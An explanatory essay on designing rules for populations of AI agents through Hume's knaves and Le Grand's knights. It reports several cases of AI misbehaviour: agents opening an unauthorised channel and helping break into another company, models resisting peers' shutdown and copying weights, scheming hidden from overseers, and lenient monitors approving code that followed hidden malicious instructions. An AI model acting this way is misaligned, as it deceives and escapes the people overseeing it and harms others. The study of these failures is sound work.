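# Designing institutions for AI agents that may be knights or knaves

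## Knaves, knights and populations of AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions towards a goal set by its operator, the person or organisation that deploys it. When agents with different operators use the same market, database or water supply, their actions affect one another, and somebody has to write rules that cover them all. Whoever writes the rules must assume something about how the agents will act where the rules leave them a choice. Philosophers and economists have argued for almost three centuries over the same assumption about people, such as whether a constitution should treat officials, or a hospital its staff, as selfish or public-spirited.

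### A shared resource and its rules

Software registries, the public sites from which programmers and their tools download ready-made code, already face this problem with AI agents. *Scaling the Open VSX Registry responsibly with rate limiting* describes how AI changed the load on the nonprofit Eclipse Foundation's registry of code editor extensions. A single developer can now direct dozens of agents and automated workflows, whose traffic can equal that of twenty or more ordinary users. The foundation turned to rate limiting, which caps how many requests a user may send in a given time.

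The main open-source software registries face heavy demand with little funding. In *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II*, the Open Source Security Foundation expects them to serve over 10 trillion downloads in 2026, while most donations come from a few donors and do not grow with demand. Sonatype, which maintains Maven Central, the main registry for Java, warned in *When OSS Growth Meets Gravity* of a drift towards a "tragedy of the commons", the overuse of a shared resource, because a fraction of organisations and automated systems takes a disproportionate share of the capacity.

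Whoever sets the download cap has to guess how operators will respond. Perhaps most would have their agents keep local copies once someone explained the cost of repeated downloads. In that case, a published guideline might be enough, and a hard cap would mostly hinder people who meant no harm. If operators would instead let their agents take whatever the servers deliver, the guideline would have no effect.

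Caps and guidelines like these are small institutions. An institution is a set of rules that turns individual actions into collective outcomes, together with any monitoring, rewards and sanctions that back the rules. Törnberg (2026) argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that AI research has concentrated on individual agents and neglected these rules, although the same population can produce very different outcomes under different rules.

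### Hume's knave and Le Grand's knight

The best-known statement of the pessimistic view is in the Scottish philosopher David Hume's 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*. Hume reported that when political writers design the checks of a constitution, their maxim is that "every man ought to be supposed a knave". A knave in this sense is an actor that pursues only its own payoff, not necessarily a criminal. Hume accepted the maxim as "true in politics" but called it "false in fact", since people are mostly more honest in private life than in a party. The essay is part of Hume's *Essays Moral, Political and Literary*, which Americans read widely when they were writing constitutions, and Alexander Hamilton repeated the maxim almost word for word.

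Julian Le Grand, a professor of social policy at the London School of Economics, took the word "knave" from Hume and paired it with "knight", an actor willing to bear a cost to benefit others or the public. *Knights, Knaves or Pawns?* (Le Grand, 1997) used the pair to explain a change in the British welfare state. Its post-war designers assumed that doctors, teachers and officials were knights and trusted them to run services in the public interest. The reformers of the late 1980s and early 1990s assumed that the same people were knaves and made hospitals and schools compete for their budgets. Le Grand judged that neither group had evidence for its view of human nature, and he preferred what he called robust policies, whose success does not depend on which view is true. *Motivation, Agency, and Public Policy* (Le Grand, 2006) describes a second scale, from pawns, who passively accept what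 others provide, to queens, who choose for themselves.

### The dilemma in numbers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes it possible to say exactly when a knave and a knight would act differently. Take two operators whose agents, A and B, use the same registry. An agent cooperates if it stores a copy of each download and reuses it. It defects if it downloads everything afresh each time, which saves its operator some trouble and slows the registry for everyone. Suppose the payoffs, in arbitrary units, are these, with A's payoff first in each cell:

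| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns one unit more by defecting whatever B does: 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. Defection is the dominant action for both agents, meaning it is each agent's best choice whatever the other does. Two knaves therefore both defect and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

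This table is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each actor gains by defecting although all would be better off if all cooperated. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) call this the strict form in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, a study of cooperation among language-model agents. They also recognise a partial form, in which an actor gains by defecting only when the others make certain choices. In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each does best to join the hunt as long as the other does, so even a knave will cooperate if it expects the other to.

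Huang and colleagues measure how far an agent is from being a knave with a single number, the prosociality weight λ (lambda). Each agent chooses the action that maximises

V = u + λ × W

where u is the agent's own payoff and W is the sum of everyone's payoffs, its own included. A knave has λ = 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, W is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does and 2 if neither does, which gives A these values:

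| | V if A cooperates | V if A defects |
|---|---|---|
| **B cooperates** | 2 + 4λ | 3 + 3λ |
| **B defects** | 0 + 3λ | 1 + 2λ |

In both rows, cooperating lowers A's own payoff by one unit and raises the total by one. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when λ is greater than 1, whatever B does. At exactly 1 the two actions tie, and mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) introduced this threshold as a measure of how hard a game makes cooperation, and also gets 1 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A threshold of 1 is less demanding than it looks because W already includes A's own payoff, so an agent with λ = 1 still gives its own payoff twice the weight of the other agent's.

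The weight changes what an agent chooses but not the payoffs. An agent with λ = 2 still cooperates when it meets a knave, so its operator gets 0 and the knave's operator gets 3.

The threshold depends on the game. An agent does better by cooperating once λ exceeds its gain from defecting divided by the resulting loss to the total. For n agents who can each give up c to provide a benefit b to every other agent, Apt and Schäfer show that the threshold is c / (b(n − 1) − c). The table above shows the case of two agents with b = 2 and c = 1, with one unit added to every payoff, which doesn't affect the choice. With eleven agents and the same b and c, the threshold falls to 1/19, because each act of cooperation now helps ten others.

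Shared resources are harder to manage when agents can vary their draw by small amounts. Apt and Schäfer show that in their model of the tragedy of the commons no finite weight makes the best outcome for the group an equilibrium. At the best level of use, a slightly larger draw barely reduces the group's earnings but raises those of the agent that takes it. A moderate weight still helps a great deal. Suppose four agents draw on a pool and each earns x(1 − X), where x is its own draw and X the total draw. Their joint earnings are highest at X = 0.5. Four knaves settle at X = 0.8 and earn 64 per cent of the maximum. Four agents with λ = 1 settle at about 0.62 and earn about 95 per cent.

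### What a motive is in an AI agent

Hume and Le Grand were writing about people, whose characters change slowly. An AI agent has a motive only in the sense that its behaviour follows a pattern, without implying that it has humanlike intentions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses words such as "negotiating" and "colluding" in the same way. The pattern comes partly from training, which leaves a language model with a disposition, a tendency to act in certain ways in situations its instructions don't cover. It also comes from the operator, who adds a goal, usually in a system prompt, the standing text that describes the model's job.

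Most of u in the equation comes from the operator's goal, so an agent can be perfectly loyal to its operator and a knave towards everyone else. *Draining the Energy Commons*, a simulation study published in July 2026, has this set-up. Four language-model agents each played a household that generates surplus electricity by day and needs power at night, and all four shared one renewable reserve. The experimenters told each agent to keep its own supply going. They didn't ask it to be greedy, and they said nothing about preserving the reserve.

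Either source of motive can change quickly. The developer of a model may release a new version, and every agent that runs on it acquires the new disposition. The goal is even easier to change. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues made their agents prosocial by adding a system prompt that told them to maximise the group's welfare. An operator can easily delete such a prompt. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* states that prosocial prompts, or extra training towards moral choices, can help when model providers and users choose to deploy them. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma, an operator that cares only about its own payoff has a reason to refuse.

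Reid and colleagues describe a gap between what an operator specifies and what the agent does when it runs. Even an agent explicitly told to conserve a resource may balance present use against future supply differently than its operator intended. Someone who writes rules for other people's agents knows even less than the operator, because organisations usually keep their agents' prompts and models private.

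### How agent populations differ from human ones

An operator can run a hundred instances of one agent, each with its own task and its own record of what it has done. This undermines any rule that gives each participant an equal share. The developer with dozens of agents at the Open VSX Registry would get dozens of shares if the registry counted agents, but only one if it counted developers. Copies can also share a flaw, and Reid and colleagues point out that the same flaw across a whole population can produce failures at a scale that a workforce of independently minded employees would not.

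Agents that belong to rival operators may still be very similar, because many organisations buy their models from the same few companies. Törnberg notes that such agents can share errors while appearing independent, so their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right. Because they share models, a training method that left one widely used model with a positive λ would spread knights across many organisations at once, but a bad update to that model could as easily remove them all.

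Human institutions also rely on lasting identities, since a doctor or merchant who cheats may lose a licence or customers. Operators can replace or reconfigure an AI agent at will, and Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and legal liability do not deter it. They add that a reputation system fails if an agent with a bad record can return under a new name. Törnberg concludes that accountability must rest on identifiable people or organisations, with records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. Hume's maxim could then apply to either the agent or its operator, but a fine can hurt only the operator.

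Populations of agents can also develop aims that no operator gave them. Törnberg recounts an incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents on internal cybersecurity tests and meant to keep them isolated. The agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided the work among themselves. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the tests. OpenAI ran all of the agents, so conflicting instructions from rival operators cannot explain what happened.

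Agent populations are easier to govern than human ones in one respect, because a researcher can run the same agents on the same task under two sets of rules and compare the results. No government can do this with its citizens. Törnberg proposes a programme of such experiments and cautions that theories of human institutions are only a starting point for it.

The old arguments about human motives therefore leave three questions for people who write rules for AI agents. What does Hume's maxim imply when an operator can change an agent's motive by editing a paragraph of its instructions? What does Le Grand's test, that a policy should work for both knights and knaves, imply for these rules? And what harm does distrust do when many of the agents would have cooperated without it?

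## Why a constitution might assume that everyone is a knave

Hume thought the maxim false as a description of people, and most economists who defend it agree. They defend it with several arguments that rest on different premises, some of which fit AI agents better than others.

*Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of *The Reason of Rules* (Brennan and Buchanan, 1985), explains why people might draft rules on an assumption they don't believe. A customer who pays in advance for a house first asks about builders' reputations and hires only one who seems honest. The customer may then still pay a lawyer to write the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract matters only if the builder turns out to be one. Whether the lawyer is worth the fee depends on how likely a default is and how much it would cost.

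The same two stages suit AI agents. A marketplace can test each agent before admitting it, and still write its rules for an agent that passes the test and cheats later. Since an operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, a test result goes out of date faster than a builder's reputation. But the builder example only explains what a contract is for. Brennan and Buchanan argue from the size of the losses that a whole constitution written for rogues is worth its drawbacks.

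### Unequal losses

They call this argument quasi-risk aversion. They claim that a person who behaves worse than average does more harm than a person who behaves better than average does good, so rules designed for the average person give too little protection. The risk aversion is "quasi" because people who care only about expected results will still act as if they disliked risk.

Suppose ten officials hold similar posts, and each does harm equal to the square of their misconduct. Nine have misconduct of 0 and one has misconduct of 10. Average misconduct is 1, and an official with misconduct of 1 would do harm of 1. But the one bad official does harm of 100, so the average harm is 10. A designer who planned for an official with average misconduct would underestimate the average harm tenfold.

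The result depends on how harm grows, as the same ten officials show under other assumptions:

| Harm done at misconduct m | Harm from an official at the average (m = 1) | Average harm of the ten officials |
|---|---|---|
| m | 1 | 1 |
| m² | 1 | 10 |
| 10 once m reaches 1, and no more after that | 10 | 1 |

The last row could describe officials who guard a secret, when the first leak does all the damage. Planning for the average official then overestimates the harm.

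Brennan and Buchanan give the example of monopolists in separate places, half of whom charge the profit-maximising price while the other half charge the competitive price out of public spirit. With straight-line demand, the loss to society is proportional to the square of the shortfall in output. A monopolist halfway between the two types would therefore cause a quarter of the loss that a profit-maximiser causes, but the actual mixture causes half of that loss on average.

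This supports assuming worse conduct than the average, but not the worst possible. A designer who wanted a single misconduct figure for all ten officials would have to choose about 3.2, the square root of 10. Treating all ten as full knaves would overestimate the harm tenfold. Brennan and Buchanan accept that the appropriate assumption lies between the average and the worst case, and that it has a drawback. They give the example of a constitutional amendment to force the US government to balance its budget, which Americans were debating in the early 1980s. It would have restrained reckless politicians, but it might also have stopped far-sighted ones from stabilising the economy. *Are Two Knaves Better than One* (Farrant and Paganelli, 2005) quotes Buchanan's account of discussing this drawback with Richard Musgrave, an economist with more faith in government. Buchanan asked whether Musgrave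 would muzzle a pet tiger in case it bit somebody, and Musgrave said no, because he might want the tiger to eat the grass.

Among AI agents, the argument applies most directly where each agent does its own damage. If each agent manages a different customer's database, a small mistake may be easy to reverse and a large one impossible. In a shared pool, harm depends on the total draw, so one agent that takes 10 units too many does the same damage as ten agents that each take 1 too many. The designer of a pool therefore has to worry about uncertainty in the total, which grows when agents run on the same model. Suppose harm is the square of ten agents' combined misconduct. If exactly one agent misbehaves at level 10, the harm is 100. If all ten run on one model, and there is a one-in-ten chance that they all misbehave at that level together, average misconduct is the same, but the harm is 10,000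 one time in ten, or 1,000 on average.

Economists have begun to work out formally how much power to give an agent that may be a friend or an enemy. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a risky medical treatment that will help 40 per cent of patients. The designer scores 1 for each patient rightly treated and −1 for each wrongly treated. Without further information, the best policy is to treat nobody, which scores 0. A friendly AI with the right data could pick out exactly the patients who need treatment, which would give the designer an average score of 0.4. A hostile AI could direct the treatment to the other 60 per cent, which would give −0.6. The designer couldn't detect the lie, because the hostile AI's report would still imply that 40 per cent of all patients need treatment. If these were the only options, the designer should use the AI as long as the weight on the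 hostile case is below 0.4.

Fudenberg and Liang show that the designer can also choose a middle option by limiting how many patients the AI can affect. Suppose 25 per cent of a population needs treatment, and the AI receives only data that separates 1 per cent of people from the rest. A hostile AI can then cause wrong treatment for at most that 1 per cent. The limit reduces the benefit if the AI is friendly, but it works even when the designer doesn't know the AI's motive.

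### Who ends up with power

The figures for the ten officials are based on a given mix of people, but Brennan and Buchanan doubt that the people who hold power resemble the public they come from. They compare political office to a monopoly sold at auction, where the bidder who plans to exploit customers most fully expects the largest profit and can afford the highest bid. Similarly, they expect the people who most want to impose their own plans on others to compete hardest for office.

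The companies behind language models may compete for office, even though the models themselves don't. If a vendor offers a marketplace an agent for free to settle disputes, the vendor may be generous or may expect to profit from the decisions, and the marketplace can't tell which from the offer. A marketplace that always accepts the cheapest bid will favour vendors with something to gain. A similar selection happens among ordinary agents because operators copy whatever earns the most, so knavish instructions can spread even if no operator set out to be a knave.

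Brennan and Buchanan also describe a process that needs no selection. They call it "Gresham's law", after the rule that bad money drives out good, and credit the idea to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Honest people who cannot tell who is wicked have to protect themselves against everyone. Suppose two players earn 10 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 11 and the cooperator loses 20. One player values the other's earnings a tenth as much as their own, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.11. This mild altruist prefers to cooperate if the partner is sure to cooperate, because cooperating is then worth 11 and defecting 9. If the partner is sure to defect, cooperating is worth −18.9 and defecting 0. The altruist should therefore cooperate only when at least about 90 per cent sure that the partner will, which is also the threshold that Brennan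 and Buchanan give for a game with the same gains from defection. If four-fifths of a population were mild altruists of this kind and the rest were knaves, everyone would defect, because the chance of meeting an altruist would be below that threshold.

Two agents could escape this trap if each could check the other's model and instructions. Operators usually keep both private, so an agent that meets a stranger knows little more about it than Hobbes's honest citizen would.

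### Knaves who check other knaves

Hume wanted to restrain knaves in power by setting them against one another. He pointed out that the House of Commons could have taken over the whole British state, since it alone could grant money, but held back because the Crown had many offices to give away. The members who wanted those offices, together with the honest members, were enough to protect the Crown.

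Farrant and Paganelli read this as a Prisoner's Dilemma that benefits the public. Members of Parliament would gain as a group by seizing power, but each gains more by defecting in return for a reward, so the conspiracy fails. On this reading, reforming only some of the knaves may be worse than reforming none. If one side becomes public-spirited and stops competing for advantage, the knaves on the other side no longer have rivals to keep them in check.

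On this reading, a single author of the rules is also dangerous, because nobody checks the author's own knavery. Hume's example was Oliver Cromwell, who took the English constitution apart and never gave up the power to rebuild it. Hume trusted the British constitution more because it had grown out of centuries of bargaining between rivals. Most rules for AI agents have the kind of author Hume feared, a company or foundation that owns the platform and can rewrite its terms.

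Rivals check each other only if they want different things. A buyer's agent has a reason to examine a seller's invoice, because the buyer pays for any overcharge. A monitor that gains nothing by finding fault has no such reason, and one whose operator shares the seller's profits has a reason to look away. An AI agent's interests come mostly from its instructions, so a platform that wants Hume's kind of check has to give the agents on each side different operators, each of whom loses money from the other's misconduct.

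### When the monitor and the monitored share a model

A platform might do all this but run the monitor, the mediator that settles disputes and the agents they oversee on the same language model. They would then have opposed goals but the same weaknesses, so a misleading argument that fools the seller's agent may also fool the monitor, even if the monitor is trying hard to find fault.

The statistics of shared errors show how much such a check is worth. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* derives a ceiling on what extra agents add when they share a base model; *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) concludes that neither more agents nor more varied prompts can remove the errors they have in common. If m agents make errors of equal size and every pair of errors has correlation ρ (rho), its formula implies that they are worth

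m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent agents, which never exceeds 1/ρ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different developers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a hundred such models would still be worth only 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

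Judging is closer to what a monitor does. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that errors in repeated samples of one model were almost perfectly correlated. Committees of different models did better, but their members still shared many errors. After adjusting for ability and subject, the study found no clear evidence that models from the same family shared more errors on bad cases than models from different families. Adding a model from a second supplier is therefore better than adding a second copy of the same model, but its judgments may not be independent.

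A monitor can also be biased towards actions that appear to be its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of actions such as software patches. When a model rated patches in a fresh conversation, a working patch had a 99 per cent chance of scoring higher than a broken one. When the model wrote and rated a patch in the same response, that chance fell to 89 per cent. In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files.

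Telling the models that they had written the code had little effect by itself. They became lenient when the action appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation, and were most lenient when they had actually just produced it. A platform can avoid much of this bias by giving the monitor a fresh conversation, even if the monitor is the same model. Khullar and colleagues note that tests on other systems' outputs miss the problem, so a monitor may look more reliable in testing than it will be in use.

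Models sometimes protect other agents as well. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where another AI faced shutdown. Without being asked to protect it, they gave misleading answers, disabled shutdown processes and tried to copy the other model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to outside servers. The rate of such behaviour was as high as 99 per cent for cooperative peers. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with four models, replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The models did not protect AI peers more strongly than people, which counts against the idea that AI systems favour their own kind. But an agent that is too lenient towards everyone is still a serious problem for a platform that relies on it for honest assessments.

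### Why parties behave worse than their members

Hume gave a different reason why the maxim is true in politics. He thought honour restrains people who act alone, but members of a party can count on its approval for whatever serves the party, and they soon learn to ignore their opponents' complaints. Majority voting makes matters worse, because even if self-interest moves only the majority, the whole assembly acts as if it had no honest members.

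Farrant and Paganelli restate the first point in terms of who bears the loss. A trader who cheats a customer bears the whole loss of reputation. In a party of n members, the loss is spread across all of them, so a member who cheats bears about 1/n of it, or 0.5% in a party of 200.

An AI agent has no honour to lose, so it might behave the same in a team as it does alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Across 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer was unethical, they compared each team of agents with a single agent running on the same model. In ten tasks, the team acted as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal; in the other two, it wrote software. The researchers based the consultancy tasks on real cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law.

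With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals but worse on ethics, which the study measured mostly by how closely the results followed Anthropic's published principles for its models. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave them an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, against 0.72 for proposals from single agents. Single agents refused unethical requests more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap.

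The causes differ from Hume's. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and agents with a narrow task, such as a financial projection, mostly stopped considering the ethics of the whole. Some agents objected, but their colleagues ignored them and left them out of later emails, so the final proposal did not reflect their objections. This resembles Hume's majority vote more than his account of honour, because the honest minority had no effect on the result.

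The effect also varies by model. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and almost vanished in a sepsis treatment task, but stayed at 0.14 in a news recommendation task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed a gap in only a few scenarios, and GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone. Hume's claim about parties is true of some models on some tasks, so a designer cannot assume it of every team, but also cannot infer that a team is safe because each member passed a test alone.

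### Robust institutions and their enforcers

These arguments give reasons to fear that a trusting institution will fail. *Robust Institutions* (Levy 2002) explains what a designer should want instead by comparing institutions with statistical methods. Suppose ten people measure a table and nine of them get 5 feet, but the tenth mistypes the result as 1,000. The mean is then 104.5 feet, while the median is still 5. When errors follow a bell curve, the mean is slightly more accurate than the median. A cautious statistician gives up that small advantage and uses the median to avoid a large error if the bell curve assumption is false.

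Levy defines a robust institution in the same way. Every institution is designed around an assumption, and a robust one has a limit on how much worse it performs when that assumption fails. Levy's example of a fragile institution is central planning. Economists once argued that a planned economy could outperform a market, assuming that planners would serve the public. When planners instead used their power to enrich themselves, nothing in the system limited the damage.

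Farrant (2004), in *Robust Institutions*, replies that the comparison optimistically assumes honest enforcement. The median resists a bad measurement whoever calculates it, but a constitutional limit on government works only if somebody enforces it. Brennan and Buchanan had compared such limits to a railing at a cliff edge and a chain on a dog, which work whatever the child or the dog wants. Constitutional rules, however, depend on judges and officials, and a theory that treats every official as a knave cannot assume that they will be honest. Farrant therefore calls institutions only contingently robust, since good rules and good enforcers depend on each other.

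Some rules for AI agents do resemble railings. A registry's server can refuse every request beyond a cap, whether it comes from a knight or a knave, and no agent can bribe it. But somebody at the registry can change the cap, and other rules, such as a ban on deceptive offers, require someone to judge each case. Automatic enforcement therefore limits Farrant's problem to administrators and judges but does not solve it.

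### Judges drawn from the same population

*Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem* (Brennan 2000) shows that courts can help even if judges are no better than anyone else, as long as some people are honest and others are knaves. Courts aren't needed if everyone is honest, and they can't help if everyone is a knave. (The Latin phrase refers to the question of who will guard the guardians.) Brennan had written the chapter on quasi-risk aversion with Buchanan, but by then thought that assuming universal knavery was "unduly restrictive".

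In Brennan's model, one player decides whether to trust another. If the first player doesn't trust the second, both get 0. If the first player does and the second keeps a promise, both get 2. If the second breaks it, the first loses 1 and the second gains 3. A share P of the population always keeps its promises, and nobody can tell who belongs to it. Without courts, the first player can expect to gain from trusting only if P is above one-third.

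Brennan then lets a cheated player appeal to a judge drawn at random from the same population. With probability P, the judge is honest and makes the cheat hand over the promised 2. A dishonest judge decides at random and also takes an amount X from the player who appealed. An appeal is worth making if

2P + (1 − P)(½ − X) > −1

where the right-hand side is what the cheated player has already lost. If X is 3.5, the player should appeal whenever P is above 0.4. If X is 10, P has to be nearly 0.75. Above the threshold, knaves know that their victims will appeal, and they do better by keeping their promises. Everybody then gets 2 and no case ever reaches a judge. Even a dishonest judge helps, because the fear of losing money in court deters cheats. A second level of appeal limits X, since a first judge who takes too much risks losing it all to the second.

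Brennan concedes two weaknesses in the model. It assumes that judges are as honest as ordinary players, although judges face greater temptation. It also requires judges to act only when a player calls on them, and somebody would have to enforce that rule.

AI agents add another difficulty. Brennan's result assumes that the judge is drawn independently of the cheat, which may not hold when agents run on the same AI model. Suppose 70 per cent of agents are trustworthy and X is 3.5. An appeal to an independent judge is then worth 2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × (−3) = 0.5, which is better than accepting a loss of 1. But if the judge runs on the same AI model as the cheat and shares its disposition, the victim already knows that the judge is dishonest, so an appeal is worth −3. Nobody appeals, and knaves no longer have a reason to keep their promises. A platform that wants Brennan's result should therefore use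 judges that run on a different AI model from the accused agent.

### Agents that hide what they do

More recently, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply the economics of delegation to AI agents in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. In a principal-agent problem, a principal gives a task to an agent that knows things the principal doesn't. The agent may hide what it does, as when an employee shirks, or what type it is, as when a seller conceals that a car is defective. They illustrate the first case with a gold mine. An owner who pays a fixed wage gets little effort from the miner and an expected profit of 1,000 dollars. If the owner instead pays 100 dollars only when the miner finds plenty of gold, the miner works hard and the expected profit rises to about 1,433 dollars.

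Rauba and colleagues see the same structure when a supervising AI agent hands out subtasks. Each sub-agent reads material that the supervisor never sees, and nobody can reliably read a model's aims from its internal calculations. They cite experiments in which models pursued their own goals and hid this from their overseers, which safety researchers call scheming. They argue that economists would call this hidden action when a model secretly works against its principal now, and hidden type when it behaves well until it gains more power.

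Rauba and colleagues answer three objections. One is that even people do not maximise their payoffs consistently, so language models may not either. They reply that assuming payoff maximisation is a useful simplification for people and fits AI agents better, because developers train them to optimise an objective. But a model shaped by rewards in training does not necessarily seek rewards afterwards, and a bonus has no effect on an agent unless its training or instructions make it pursue bonuses.

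Rauba and colleagues argue that better technology will not let supervisors see everything, because even full access to a model's internals would not reveal its intentions. Monitoring also takes effort, and a supervisor that checked every step would have little reason to delegate the work. This second argument is stronger, and it would hold even if researchers learned to read models much better than they can now. Critics might also doubt that anyone can design incentives that work as well on AI agents as on people. Rauba and colleagues answer that a designer can both reward good results and restrict what agents are able to do. Restriction is the safer choice for AI agents because it does not depend on how they respond to rewards.

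The experiments by Shen and colleagues show the limits of the approach. Their teams did worse even though no agent pursued a private goal, because the managers' instructions for each subtask left out the ethical constraints on the whole task. A bonus for honest reporting would not have restored those constraints.

### Offices and ordinary participants

Hume applied the maxim to the "checks and controuls" of a constitution, and so to the people who hold power under it. Some AI agents are in a similar position, such as monitors that look for broken rules, mediators that propose settlements and judges that decide disputes. The case for treating agents as knaves is weaker when they are ordinary participants that download packages or buy and sell goods.

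An office-holder's misconduct spreads further than a participant's. At a registry, a participant can do no more damage than its download cap allows, while a monitor that ignores abuse lets every participant exceed the cap. Offices also attract operators who hope to profit from them, and a fault in one widely used model can disable several checks at once. Checking office-holders also takes comparatively little work. A platform with 10,000 participants might have five monitors, and carefully auditing all five would take far less work than auditing everyone else the same way. If most of the population is cooperative, strict controls on participants fall mostly on knights. They may even turn some knights into knaves, as critics of the maxim have argued about people.

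In Brennan and Buchanan's builder example, the customer hires a lawyer only if a default would cost more than the fee. The same comparison gives a rough test for where the stricter treatment belongs. It will often justify auditing a judge in thousands of disputes, but usually not an agent that downloads a few files a day.

The test should apply to each task, because an agent can hold an office for only a few minutes. In the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied, the agents that wrote code also approved one another's work. In one case, an agent wrote an evaluation script that favoured misinformation, because misinformation drew more views, and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced ranking system, but it approved the script without pointing out the conflict.

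## Le Grand's policies for knights and knaves alike

Comparing a lawyer's fee with the cost of a default works only if the customer has some idea how often builders cheat. Le Grand thought neither side in the debate over the British welfare state had any idea how common knaves were. In his 1997 article, he therefore asks what a designer should do without knowing whether a rule will apply to knights or to knaves.

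### The hospital that pays for performance

When policymakers don't know whether people are knights or knaves, Hume's advice to design for knaves seems at first to be the safer choice. A "knights strategy", which trusts people to serve the public, could be disastrous if they are knaves, while a "knaves strategy", which relies on self-interest, seems to do little harm if they are knights. Le Grand illustrates the second claim with a hospital that pays fixed salaries and checks nobody's work. Most of its doctors do their best for patients, often at considerable personal sacrifice, but a few consultants (senior specialists) spend their time on the golf course or on their investments, and the damage threatens the hospital's survival. The managers then introduce performance-related pay. The knights carry on as before, since money was never their reason for working hard, and the knaves now have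 a financial reason to do their jobs.

The example fails if the new pay turns knights into knaves. A doctor whose income jumps may wonder whether she had been underpaid, and may start to pursue her own interests. Richard Titmuss, an earlier professor at the London School of Economics, made a similar argument against paying blood donors. A defender of the knaves strategy can reply that this doesn't matter, because a converted knight will respond to the right incentives exactly as the original knaves do.

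Le Grand had two objections to this reply. He found it distasteful to set up a system that turns knights into knaves when society regards public spirit as morally better than self-interest. He also doubted that the system would be free of loopholes, because people can often manipulate a measure of performance.

The distaste has less force when the knights are software agents, whose motives are only patterns of behaviour, but the practical objection still applies fully. Suppose, as an invented example, that eight of ten doctors are knights who each provide 10 units of care and two are knaves who each provide 2, for a total of 84. The hospital introduces performance pay, which rewards only 8 of the 10 units because the hospital can count operations but not the time a doctor spends explaining them. Each knave now provides 8 units, so the total rises to 96 if the knights don't change. But each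 knight who becomes a knave drops from 10 units to 8, so six conversions bring the total back to 84 and eight bring it down to 80. If the hospital could measure everything, the total would be 100 however many knights converted, so lost goodwill harms patients only where the measure has gaps.

Le Grand also considered keeping policies that rely on knights while trying to produce more knights. He linked this idea to the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who wanted to re-educate citizens in civic virtue, but found him vague about how to do it. Le Grand suggested that laws such as a minimum wage might help by expressing disapproval that employers come to share. Developers of language models can use training, which is more direct, although a system prompt can still override the result.

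### One act for both motives

Le Grand preferred to accept that we don't know whether people are knights or knaves and look for policies that work either way. His best-documented example is a pair of British schemes for improving the premises of general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors). Under one, a GP who bought new premises received an annual payment roughly equal to the interest on a mortgage for the full price. The other paid up to two-thirds of the cost of improving a surgery the GP already owned. Better premises appealed to knights because they helped patients, and to knaves because they raised the value of the doctor's property.

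A 1992 survey by Hambros, a bank, found that spending through the two schemes was £6,500 a year per GP, compared with £620 for maintaining and refurbishing GPs' suites in health centres, which were mostly publicly owned. Le Grand took the gap as a sign of success. It shows that the schemes brought in money, but not that they appealed to both motives, because pure knaves would also have invested in property at the state's expense. GPs who chose to own their premises may also have differed from those who worked in health centres.

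His second example, GP fund-holding, is weaker. Fund-holders had a budget for their patients' care and could keep any surplus if they spent it for patients' benefit, for example on better premises or on extra staff who would also lighten the doctors' workload. But a knave could create a surplus by sending too few patients to hospital and spend it on better premises.

Le Grand wanted to apply the same idea to long-term care for older people. Britain's means test paid only for those whose assets were below a certain level, so it punished people who had saved and encouraged others to hide what they owned. He proposed that the state pay for a basic level of care and match any private contribution above it pound for pound, up to a limit. If a daughter added £50 a week, her father would get £100 of extra care. A knave saving for their own old age would get the same match as a relative who gave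 out of kindness, and neither would gain by hiding assets. He conceded that matching gives more to those who can contribute more. He proposed a similar match for pensions, paid for by ending tax reliefs that cost about half as much as the state pension.

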